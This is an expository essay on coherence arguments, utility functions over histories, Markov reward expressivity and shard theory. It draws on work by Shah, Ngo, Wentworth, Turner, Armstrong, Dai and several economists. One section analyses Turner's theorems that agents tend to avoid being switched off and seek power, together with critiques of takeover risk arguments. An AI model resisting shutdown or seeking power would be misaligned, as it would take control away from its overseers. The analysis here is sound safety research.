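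A forgetful agent may also need to randomize. For example, a robot might have to turn left at the first of two identical-looking junctions and right at the second. If it can't remember whether it has already turned, always turning left or always turning right fails, but tossing a coin each time succeeds in one run out of four. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that agents without memory never need to randomize when an observation could have come from only one state, but here it could have come from either junction. The example is consistent with the result about averages, because that result compares policies that can use the whole history, and a robot with a memory would succeed every time.

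### How little one policy reveals

Fitting a utility function to a policy is much easier than satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the axioms concern an agent's preferences between all possible lotteries, and a policy determines only a few of those preferences.

Even a complete description of a robot's policy, including what the robot would do after its own mistakes, can leave most of its preferences between possible histories undetermined. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions at each of ten steps and chance plays no part. There are then 1,024 possible histories and 523,776 pairs of them. Each choice implies that the history the robot would end up with ranks above every history the rejected action could have led to. At the first step, the rejected action could have led to 512 histories. At the second step there are two possible situations, one after each first action,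 and in each the rejected action could have led to 256 histories, which makes 512 again. Every later step also adds 512 ranked pairs, for a total of 5,120, or about 1% of all pairs. The policy also doesn't determine how the robot would rank gambles, such as whether it would prefer a 10% chance of one history to a 12% chance of another.

Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), explained why watching an agent for longer doesn't fill these gaps. The preferences in the theorem are hypothetical and belong to a single moment. The outcomes are mutually exclusive, so once one has happened, the agent's preferences among the rest no longer matter. Shah's construction therefore shows that the agent's choices are compatible with some preferences that satisfy the axioms, but not that the agent has such preferences.

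### Items, rooms and errands

Shah's construction always works because histories contain everything a policy can respond to. Most policies respond to much less, and the utility function has to distinguish only the situations the policy distinguishes.

If the outcome is just the item delivered, the robot's opposite choices in the two rooms maximize a utility function only if that function gives juice and the book equal utility. But a function that gives every outcome equal utility fits any robot's behavior, because every choice maximizes it.

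Including the room in the outcome removes the conflict if the robot has to stay in the room where it starts. If it can move between rooms, the juice in the kitchen and the book in the study must have equal utility, or the robot would always walk to the better one. A robot in the kitchen is then indifferent between taking the juice and walking to the study for the book. A small penalty for walking makes it prefer the juice, but the penalty depends on the route the robot took, so the outcome must include the route as well as the room.

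A different robot alternates between bringing juice and bringing the book. Someone takes each item away, so nothing in the room shows what the robot brought last. A utility function over rooms and items can fit the robot's choices only by assigning both items equal utility. If the outcome also includes the previous item, a utility function can fit the alternation. For a robot whose choices depended on its past errands in a more complicated way, the outcome might need to include the whole history.

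| The utility of each delivery may depend on | Robot that chooses by room | Robot that alternates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the item | only as a tie | only as a tie |
| the room and the item | yes | only as a tie |
| the room, the item and the previous item | yes | yes |
| the whole history | yes | yes |

The table assumes that the robot can't choose its room and that past errands carry no information. If the robot looks in the fridge because it found the cupboard empty a minute ago, its choice depends on its history, but a utility function over juice alone can still explain it, because the empty cupboard affected only where the robot expects to find juice. Knowing only that a robot's behaviour depends on earlier events isn't enough to tell whether those events affected what it expects or what it values.

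Some human aims depend on the past in the stronger sense. Ngo gave the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether the writer succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. In another example, which Ngo credited to Shah, someone wants to play a great song all the way through and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

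The choice of outcomes also affects which behaviour counts as incoherent. Ngo considered a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. This is incoherent if outcomes are cities, because the traveller has spent $150 to end up back at the start, but it can be coherent if outcomes are whole journeys, because the traveller may like round trips. Ngo added that the state of the world is never quite the same at the end, because the traveller is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt. A utility function over fully detailed states can therefore fit the round trip too. Ruling that out requires choosing to ignore differences such as sunburn and memories, and no theorem specifies which differences to ignore. Ngo later doubted that his two formal definitions of coherence were useful but stood by the broad argument.

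### Values that depend only on the final state

In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell proved, for a simplified world, exactly which policies a utility function over final states can fit. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, the run ends at a fixed time, and only the final state has value. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth and Lorell ask whether a policy is optimal for some set of values that aren't all equal.

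Some policies maximize a utility function over states only if it gives every state the same utility. Suppose an agent can get from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. Staying in state A when it could have gone to B is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B. But the agent also stays in B if it starts there, so B must be worth at least as much as A. The same holds for every pair, so all the states must be worth the same.

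The general proof extends this example. For each state and time, note the final state that the policy leads to, and draw an arrow from it to every other final state that the agent could have reached from there. The policy is optimal if and only if no arrow points from a less valuable final state to a more valuable one. There are two cases:

- If it is possible to follow arrows from every final state to every other, all their values must be equal, and the policy fits only the trivial utility function.
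- If it isn't, put final states in the same group whenever the arrows lead from each to the other. There are at least two groups, and the arrows between groups never form a loop, since a loop would have merged them. The groups can then stand in a line with all arrows pointing down it. Values that fall from each group to the next make the policy optimal, and they aren't all equal.

Suppose that the juice robot's final state is whatever is on the table in the evening. It could leave juice or a book from either room, but it leaves juice if it starts in the kitchen and a book if it starts in the study. Since it picks each over the other in one of the rooms, any utility function it maximizes must value them equally. If those are the only possible final states, the robot fits only the trivial utility function, which gives every state the same value. But if it could also have left the table empty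 and never does, then it is optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 to juice, 1 to a book and 0 to an empty table.

Policies also rarely fail this test. Suppose an agent takes a single step and can go from any of ten states to any of the ten. It then has ten billion possible policies. A policy fails only if its ten starting states lead to ten different final states, which is true of about one policy in 2,800. A policy that reaches only nine of the states passes, because a utility function can value those nine equally and the tenth less. If the test also requires the policy to be the only optimal one, only ten of the ten billion pass, one for each state the agent could always go to. Under Shah's construction with discounting, all ten billion would pass.

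Wentworth and Lorell emphasize that the result depends on giving no value to earlier steps. If earlier steps can have value, one can always reward whatever the policy does by enough to outweigh everything later. Even a small penalty for moving makes staying put optimal. They conclude that coherence restricts an agent only to the extent that the agent acts now for the sake of something far away in time or space.

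The theorem still holds approximately for agents that are only nearly optimal, and it extends easily to state transitions that involve some chance. But the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state. One reader objected that coherence theorems normally start from preferences and derive a utility function, while this one takes values over final states as given. The objection is correct, though it matters less for testing whether a particular kind of utility function fits a particular policy.

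### What a reward function can express

Reinforcement learning mostly scores agents step by step, which falls between scoring only final states and scoring whole histories. The designer gives each step a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on what the agent has just observed and done. The agent's total is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted. If a deterministic policy depends only on the latest observation, Shah's numbers with discounting are already a Markov reward, so the robot that chooses by room has one.

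When a designer would accept any of several policies, there may be no Markov reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, where any of the four directions will do. No Markov reward makes only those four policies optimal.

For example, suppose the household robot visits both the kitchen and the study, and its owner wants it to bring the same thing in both, either juice or a book. If both of these policies are optimal, then juice and a book must both be best choices in each room, so bringing juice in the kitchen and a book in the study is also optimal. A utility function over whole histories, however, can express the owner's preference by giving 1 to consistent runs and 0 to mixed ones.

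Abel and colleagues found that this problem isn't rare. They generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them, and the share that a reward could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does, and they proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

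Bowling and colleagues asked when the "reward hypothesis" is true, which is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. They start with preferences between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function $u$ over histories, and it can always be turned into rewards by setting the reward at each step to the change in $u$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty one, but computing them may require remembering everything that has happened.

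To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom. Let $t$ be a single step, meaning one observation and one action, and let $t\cdot A$ be the history $A$ with that step added at the front. The axiom requires that adding $t$ to two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that doesn't depend on the histories:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A)-u(B)\bigr).$$

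If $B$ is the empty history and its utility is 0, this becomes $u(t\cdot A)=u(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A)$. The first term is a reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount on everything after it, which gives a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues also proved the converse, so the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward with a discount that can vary from step to step but never exceeds 1. They checked a version of the theorem in Lean, a computer proof system.

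The robot that alternates between bringing juice ($J$) and bringing a book ($B$), in a room that always looks the same, breaks the fifth axiom. After juice it strictly prefers a book, so $u(J\cdot B) > u(J\cdot J)$, and by the axiom $u(B) > u(J)$. After a book it strictly prefers juice, so by the same reasoning $u(J) > u(B)$, which is a contradiction. If a note on the wall recorded the last errand, the observations would differ, the contradiction would disappear, and a Markov reward would exist.

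*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) showed that if an agent's preferences about the future don't depend on its past, its utility consists of a reward for each step and a factor that multiplies the utility of everything after it. A stricter axiom removes the factor and leaves a plain sum of rewards. For goal-seeking agents, an even stricter axiom makes each reward the difference in some function between the new state and the old. These differences cancel when added, so only the first and last states affect the total.

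Giving the agent several rewards at once also weakens the requirements, and may seem more natural for an agent with several shards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards characterizes it, even when no single reward can. Bowling and colleagues replied that using several rewards means giving up at least one of their axioms. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a designer who keeps a single reward has to assume that the agent's goals never include two things that it can't compare or measure on a common scale. An agent whose shards for juice and books have no common scale may break that assumption, even though a utility function over histories will still fit whatever it does.

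## Does either description rule anything out?

Every deterministic policy maximizes some utility function over whole histories, so learning that an agent maximizes one doesn't help predict what it will do next. Shards have the same problem if a theorist can posit a new one for each new behaviour, because they could then explain any behaviour. To get testable predictions from either account, someone has to restrict it in advance, for example by fixing what counts as an outcome or what can activate a shard.

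### Dividing outcomes

In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier asked what "utility" would have to mean for decision theory to work as a theory of practical rationality. One obstacle is that a defender of the theory can make any pattern of choice fit it by dividing the outcomes finely enough. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains the problem with an example from the philosopher John Broome.

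Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, yet Maurice doesn't seem irrational. The usual remedy is to count staying at home as two outcomes, one with cowardice and one without. Maurice's preferences are then transitive, because he ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice.

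The same remedy works on any circular preferences. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a modeller can divide A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", then rank the first above B and the second below C. Filipović applies this to Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb's preferences then satisfy transitivity just as Maurice's do. Broome saw that transitivity rules nothing out if modellers may divide outcomes however they like.

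Filipović reports that Dreier's solution was to ask about choices nobody could face. Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above the mountains, so if his preferences are transitive, he must also rank home without cowardice above the mountains. Nobody can offer him that choice, because refusing the mountains is what makes staying at home cowardly. Dreier thought Maurice could still imagine it. If he finds he would pick the mountains, his preferences are intransitive after all.

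Filipović replies that Herb could easily have the matching imaginary preferences, in which case he passes Dreier's test too. Some agents would fail the test, but no one can identify them from a record of their actual choices.

Broome preferred to restrict how outcomes are divided, counting two as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This requires a judgment about which preferences are rational, and the axioms don't supply one. Suppose that if Maurice refused to climb a mountain, he would spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. Filipović sees no clear way to decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to divide the outcome.

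Someone who only wants to predict an agent doesn't have to settle this, because they can choose a list of outcomes before they watch the agent and keep to it. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the example of a person who takes the apple when the options are an apple, a banana and a coconut, but takes the banana when the coconut is missing. No strict ranking of the three fruits fits both choices, so two observations are enough to refute the claim that this person chooses by such a ranking. With more items, the claim rules out a larger share of the possible choices. With four, there are 20,736 ways to pick one item from every possible set of options, and only 24 of them fit a strict ranking.

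### A function that every network minimizes

On AXRP, Pope made a similar charge using neural networks. Researchers sometimes rewrite a network as an explicit optimizer in order to study its architecture. They derive an "energy function" from the network's weights, such that the output with the lowest energy is always the one the network would have produced. The simplest example is the squared distance from the network's own output:

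$$E(x,y)=\lVert y-f(x)\rVert^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output for the input $x$, and $y$ is any candidate output. The energy is 0 if $y$ equals $f(x)$ and positive otherwise, so the network always minimizes it. But nobody can calculate $E$ without running the network first. The energy functions that researchers use are less trivial than this one, but Pope still considered them "no more informative than the weights of the neural network itself".

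Pope expected defenders of expected utility to answer that a utility function is about the world, whereas an energy function is about numbers inside a network. He remained sceptical because the two are so similar mathematically, yet an energy function contains nothing that looks like a preference.

The defenders' answer is good, though. If a function of cartons delivered and glasses broken correctly predicted what a robot would do, it would be informative to anyone who had seen only the robot's weights. Pope's example shows that a network's minimizing something isn't enough to infer that it has a goal. The example doesn't count against a utility function over a short list of outcomes in the world, if one fits. Pope doubted that one would. He thought a utility function that reproduced a person's behaviour would be extremely complicated, and nothing like the usual examples of apples, pears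 and money.

### Preferring simple explanations

An obvious response is to choose the simplest utility function that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied such a rule for agents that make mistakes, as people do. They describe an agent with a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which contains all the agent's biases and errors and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair explains the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$, and the pair's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

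Three silly explanations always fit. For the robot with the juice and the book, they are:

- The robot wants nothing. Its reward is 0 everywhere, and its planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.
- The robot wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for the action its policy takes and 0 for any other, as in Shah's construction, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
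- The robot hates everything it does. Its reward is −1 for the action its policy takes and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All of these are nearly as short as an explanation can be. To see why, take the shortest pair that explains the policy. A program can apply that planner to that reward function to get the policy, and a few more lines will turn the policy into any of the silly pairs. If the extra lines add at most $c$ to the length, then

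$$K(\text{silly pair}) \le K(\text{shortest pair}) + c \le K(\text{true pair}) + c,$$

where $K$ stands for complexity. So a preference for short explanations can never favour the true one by more than $c$.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward in any explanation and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the policy stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. Someone who wants to be healthy and plans fairly well could therefore be mistaken for someone who wants to be ill and plans very badly, and an assistant that made this mistake would try to make them ill.

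Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the true explanation of a person is much longer than the silly ones, and they argue for this but don't prove it. A true explanation has to specify the size of every bias. For example, people change how much they will pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol.

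However, a silly explanation may be short only because the policy is short, and the policy may be short because the agent pursues a simple goal. If so, the shortest program for the policy probably contains something like a planner and a goal, even if a few extra lines relabel them. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposed a similar test, which counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as a maximizer of expected utility.

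Fernandez considers a robot that does nothing but twitch, an example he took from Shah. One program could predict its behavior by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and search for the action that maximizes a utility function made to fit the twitching. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing that the first doesn't. Fernandez compares saying that the robot maximizes this function to saying that the lady down the street is a witch and made it twitch.

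An agent's goal is worth mentioning when it replaces a long list of the agent's moves. Suppose a robot always takes the shortest route to a charger in a warehouse of 100 squares. Listing its move on every square takes 200 bits, or 2 per square, since there are four directions. A route-planning program might take 5,000 bits, plus 7 to specify the charger's square, so the list is much shorter. But if the robot does the same in 1,000 warehouses with different shelf arrangements, the list grows to 200,000 bits, while the program still takes 5,007. Unlike the list, the program also predicts the robot's route through a warehouse where it hasn't been tested.

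Shah replied that the definition is too broad to support an argument about danger. Many people without technical training, including his relatives, understand a laptop best by treating it as something with goals, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection works against a looser version that Fernandez also offered, in which a system seems goal-directed to someone if they predict it best by treating it as having goals. The version about the shortest program avoids the objection because it doesn't depend on what Shah's relatives know about laptops.

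Another reader had a more practical objection. To find out whether a maximizer predicts a system best, someone has to work out what the system does, and by then they could check directly whether it deceives people. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. So Fernandez's definition excludes some systems, such as the twitching robot, but it may be very hard to apply to a large network.

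### What histories do to predictions about power

Turner's theorems about power-seeking, which predate shard theory, show how much a prediction can depend on the choice of outcomes. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or stay on and go to one of three rooms, which gives four possible outcomes. If the utility of each outcome is drawn at random from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require the robot to stay on, so staying on is best three times in four.

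Now suppose utility depends on the robot's actions. A robot that stays on can give its motors any of three commands. In the model, a robot that is off can give the same three commands, but they have no effect. Staying on and being off therefore each allow three action histories, so staying on is best only half the time.

The dependence of utility on history is not quite the reason the prediction fails, as we can see by giving the robot ten moves instead of one. If it stays on, it can visit the rooms in $3^{10}$ = 59,049 different sequences, but if it is off, there is still only one possible sequence.

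| Utility depends on | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | How often staying on is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the final room | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| the sequence of ten rooms | 1 | 59,049 | 99.998% |
| the sequence of ten commands | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

The prediction becomes much stronger when utility can depend on past events in the world. It no longer holds when utility can also depend on the robot's own commands, because the robot then loses nothing by being switched off. Turner concluded that the best behaviour for a random utility function over action histories will tend to look like random twitching. Shah's construction uses utility functions of this kind.

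The three-in-four figure doesn't require a maximizer, either. Turner later showed that agents minimizing their utility have the same tendency. In the example, the worst of the four outcomes is also in one of the three rooms three times in four. The prediction therefore comes from counting outcomes and drawing utilities at random, but people don't choose goals for robots at random.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that theorems of this sort establish much less than the argument for catastrophic risk requires. Power could be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, let alone pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A defender of utility functions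 can include all of these values in a single function that gives robbing the bank a low score. But that function isn't drawn at random, so the three-in-four figure doesn't apply to it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power helps with a wide range of goals, but thinks the idea may predict little. One reason is that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. An observer has to know something about what a particular robot values to predict firmly whether it will let someone switch it off.

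### Preferences inside the agent

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that knowing an agent is coherent can be informative even if it rules out no behavior. A coherent agent might want to perform one exact series of twitches, but if few real agents want anything like that, learning that an agent is coherent should make people expect less twitching. This is correct, but the information comes from an assumption about which preferences are common, much as Turner's figures come from drawing utilities at random.

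Her other argument is about what happens inside the agent. Imagine an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for no more than the original membership offered. These choices could still be coherent from the outside, because the program might like agreeing to things, or might like gym costs whose prime factors have a larger sum.

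But suppose the program is actually driven by three preferences: for its owner to have a gym membership, for its owner to have a better one, and for its owner to have money. Suppose also that it weighs these differently each time it compares two offers. It is then wasting money that it wants its owner to keep. Grace concludes that coherence rules out some combinations of behaviour and inner preferences, even if it never rules out a behaviour on its own.

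Grace also compares two couples in parked cars. One couple are happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, so the same description fits the behaviour of both, but she expects the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

This gives coherence real content, but only for someone who can discover an agent's preferences without relying on its choices. An as-if utility isn't enough, because it is inferred from those choices. Grace admits that it is often unclear what inside an agent should count as a preference, and that the coherence arguments don't obviously apply to an agent that has only tendencies to act. The household robot may have only such tendencies. If nothing inside it compares juice with books, it has no inner preference that its choices in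 the two rooms could contradict.

### How many shards may a theorist use?

The arguing couple could also stand for two shards in one agent, and positing too many shards is as easy as dividing outcomes too finely. Chan remarked that almost any policy can be cut into fragments, even that of an agent that calculates expected utilities. For example, a robot that always prefers books has one fragment for fetching books in the kitchen and another for fetching them in the study. Chan found shard theory informative in its further claim that the fragments care about different things, such as juice or candy, but he said this didn't match his own experience of his mind.

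Shah's construction also works for shards, with few changes. The agent has one shard for each action it can take, and each shard has a strength of 1 and favours only its own action. A shard's activation is 1 after every history where the policy takes that shard's action next, and 0 after all others. Under the multiplication rule, the push for the policy's action is always 1 and the push for any other action is 0. Five shards are therefore enough to describe any behaviour of a robot with five possible actions.

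Economists have studied how many motives it takes to explain choices when the motives have more structure. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider a person who picks one item from each possible set drawn from $N$ items. The theorist may use several rankings of the items, and a choice is explained if at least one ranking puts the chosen item above everything else in the set.

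They prove that $N-1$ rankings are always enough. They choose an item $b$ that the person doesn't pick from the full set, and for every other item they write a ranking that puts that item first and $b$ second. If the person picks something other than $b$, the ranking that starts with it explains the choice. If the person picks $b$, at least one item must be missing from the set, because the person doesn't pick $b$ from the full set. In the ranking that starts with a missing item, $b$ is then the best available option.

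For example, a diner orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. One ranking can't explain this, but two can:

- steak, chicken, frog's legs
- frog's legs, chicken, steak

The ranking that puts steak first explains why the diner orders steak when the menu includes frog's legs. When it doesn't, the diner orders chicken, which the other ranking places above steak. But the diner may just believe that a restaurant that serves frog's legs can be trusted to cook a steak.

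Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of items $N$ grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than $N-1$ rankings can explain tends to 0. A theorist who says that three rankings explain someone's choices among a hundred items is therefore making a bold claim, since almost every possible pattern would be inconsistent with it. Kalai and colleagues treat an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it requires.

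Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows an easy rule, but explaining it for a list of $N$ wines takes $\log_2 N$ rankings, rounded up, which is 10 for 1,000 wines. If a voter always picks the middle candidate on a line from left to right, the theorist needs more than 9,400 rankings for 10,000 candidates, but at most 9,901. They suggest that it might be better to describe this voter as balancing two opposite motives in every choice.

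Shards can balance each other because several can influence a choice at once. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) studied models in which several "selves", each with a utility function, jointly produce every choice. They found that even if a researcher knows how the selves combine, such a model typically has no testable implications without a limit on the number of selves.

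An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), shows that under one additional assumption, and apart from exceptional cases, a theorist needs at most five selves for each "mistake", which is roughly a choice that conflicts with a single ranking. If an agent makes 20 mistakes, about 100 selves would be enough to explain all the agent's choices. A model limited to three selves could fail to explain them.

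Limiting the number of shards is not enough by itself. The five-shard robot can fit any policy because its shards' activations can follow any pattern, which makes the shards uninformative. Dietrich and List address this problem in their model of choice, in which the situation affects what a person cares about. The modeller must list in advance the features that might matter, and the person must care about the same things in any two situations that share all the listed background features. If the list included every conceivable feature, the model could again fit almost anything.

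One of their characters, William, politely avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, but the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners and take the biggest fruit. Offered two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. If someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the basket, he takes the banana. The modeller can't say that chocolate affects William at one party but not at another unless some other feature on the list differs between the parties. This rule also lets the modeller predict what William will take from baskets he has never seen. William is much like an agent with a politeness shard that chocolate deactivates, so shard theorists could adopt the rule too.

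### Lab coats and chihuahuas

According to Turner, the history of reinforcement determines which features belong on the list for a shard. In a comment on Udell's overview, he wrote that one can't explain just any behaviour by saying a shard caused it, because shards activate in situations like those in which past reinforcement strengthened them.

Turner used obedience as an example. In well-known experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Experimenters don't get the same result by showing people a dog or a bright blue painting. He thinks the man activates shards for deferring to others and for maintaining social relationships, because those shards were strengthened in similar situations. He wrote that, according to shard theory, normal people are unlikely to become especially deferential around chihuahuas. If one person did, something in their past learning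 would have to explain it.

This does restrict shard theory, though the participants' obedience to the man in the lab coat isn't strong evidence for it. Expected-utility theory can also explain that obedience, because the participants may believe that a scientist knows what is safe. The two explanations make different predictions if the participants learn that the man is an actor. People who obeyed only because of that belief should stop. A deference shard should keep some of its influence, since the coat and the commanding manner are still there. A utility theorist could add a taste for obeying people in lab coats to the utility function, but would have had no reason to do so before seeing the result.

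A history of reinforcement can also leave several shards possible, as it did for Brown and Young's maze agents. If an agent was rewarded for reaching red crosses, its history gives no reason to expect a special attraction to blue squares, but it doesn't determine whether the agent favours red objects or crosses.

Turner's restriction is hard to enforce for people, because nobody has a full record of what reinforced their behaviour. A theorist can always explain a behaviour by supposing some childhood event, such as a memorable meeting with a chihuahua. Engineers who train a robot can record every reward. Suppose the household robot was rewarded for bringing juice only in the kitchen and a book only in the study, while the owner's clothes changed from day to day without affecting the rewards. We can't tell from this record whether the juice shard responds to the fridge or to the tiled floor,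 but the record does imply that the colour of the owner's shirt shouldn't matter. If the robot brought a book in the kitchen whenever the owner wore green, and the record showed no chance link between green and books, Turner's version of shard theory would have made a wrong prediction.

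## Would an agent made of shards turn itself into a utility maximizer?

Suppose the household robot is carrying a book when it enters the kitchen, where a machine offers to swap the book for a carton of juice and one unit of the robot's battery charge. The kitchen activates the robot's juice shard, so it accepts. In the study, another machine offers to swap the juice for the book, again taking one unit of charge, and the robot accepts. After three rounds, it has lost six units of charge and is holding the book it started with.

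The machines have run a money pump on the robot if all that matters is which item it holds and how much charge it has left. But if the room matters too, having juice in the kitchen and a book in the study three times each may have been worth six units of charge.

However, the robot may be wasting charge even if the room matters. Suppose it could use two units of charge once to get a carton of its own, then keep the carton in the kitchen and the book in the study. It would have the same item on each visit as before, and four more units of charge. Neither shard would lose anything, but neither will make this happen if it responds only to the room the robot is in. The argument that shards will merge starts from losses like this one, which every shard would be better off avoiding.

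### Dogs, diamonds and weights

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, asked Turner whether a shard agent would eventually become something like an expected utility maximizer, perhaps because its shards agreed on a compromise or because some of them overpowered the rest. Turner expected that a wide range of shard agents would. In his example, an agent cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. Its dog shard sometimes makes it daydream about dogs when it should be working, so it ends up with fewer of both. Turner thinks that with enough time and enough ability to modify itself, the agent would settle on a way of making decisions that doesn't work against its own goals.

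Some invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose the agent gets four dogs and four diamonds if its shards don't coordinate. If they do, it can follow a dog plan, which yields six dogs and five diamonds, or a diamond plan, which yields five dogs and seven diamonds. Both shards prefer either plan to what they get now, but they disagree about which plan is better. They could settle the matter by giving dogs a weight of $w$ and diamonds a weight of $1-w$, and adding up:

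| Plan | Dogs, diamonds | Score if $w$ = 3/4 | Score if $w$ = 1/4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no coordination | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| dog plan | 6, 5 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| diamond plan | 5, 7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The dog plan scores highest if $w$ is above 2/3, the diamond plan scores highest if it is below, and failing to coordinate never does. So the shards have a reason to adopt some weighted sum, but the argument doesn't determine which weights they should use.

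The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities under two conditions. The members' preferences over lotteries and the group's must all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group must adopt any preference or indifference that all its members share. This result applies to shards only if each shard has a utility function of its own. Turner's candy shard, with its few thousand small rules, may not have one.

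Even "equal weights" has no clear meaning until the shards share a scale. With $w$ = 1/2, the diamond plan beats the dog plan by 6 to 5.5. If the agent counts the same diamonds in pairs, the diamond plan yields 3.5 pairs and the dog plan 2.5, and both plans score 4.25.

Bargaining could set the weights. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two parties should maximize the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. The dog plan adds two dogs and one diamond, for a product of 2, while the diamond plan adds one dog and three diamonds, for a product of 3. If the shards can also choose between the plans at random, the best agreement gives the dog plan a 25% chance, for a product of 3.125. But if the agent would get five dogs without an agreement, the best agreement gives the dog plan a 75% chance.

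The dog shard's bargaining position may therefore depend on where the shards bargain. An agent that works out its utility function in a kennel could give dogs more weight than one that does so in a jeweller's shop, and it would then use those weights everywhere. Turner left open how the bargaining would go.

He wrote that utility "was made by the agent, for the agent", and he thought the shards would adopt a utility function only as a rule of thumb for making decisions well. They would reject one if they could foresee that it would lead the agent to fill half the universe with tiny things that barely counted as dogs. They also wouldn't spend much effort working out what to do in strange situations they didn't expect to meet.

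Dai asked why the shards would stop there. An explicit utility function that represented both shards' values would ensure that they never obstructed each other again, even in unforeseen situations. It would also make it easy for the agent to merge with other agents like itself. Dai's argument is strong if the agent can work out such a function with little effort. Otherwise, Turner's agent may coordinate only in the situations it expects to be in, and keep contradicting itself elsewhere.

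### Planners and reflexes

A single goal could also replace the shards without any agreement between them. One thesis in Chan's outline is that the more agentic shards, which can plan, will gain control over the others. For example, a fitness shard that predicts the effect of seeing an Oreo can make the agent hide it in a cupboard, while a snack shard that is only a reflex can't plan a countermeasure, such as hiding the running shoes. If the agent stops buying Oreos, the reflex may never activate again.

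This process would reduce the number of shards that matter, but not necessarily to one. If the dog shard and the diamond shard can both plan, each can arrange situations that favor it and hinder the other. The agent then ends up with four dogs and four diamonds again until the two shards reach an agreement.

Ngo has described another route, in which values become more systematic. Someone may start with separate feelings about helping a friend, keeping a promise and sharing food. Later they see these as instances of one principle, such as promoting everyone's welfare, and eventually they follow the principle even where it conflicts with their original feelings. A utilitarian who has reasoned this way is much closer to having a single utility function than a child is. But people who systematize their values don't all arrive at the same principle, and many people never try to systematize theirs.

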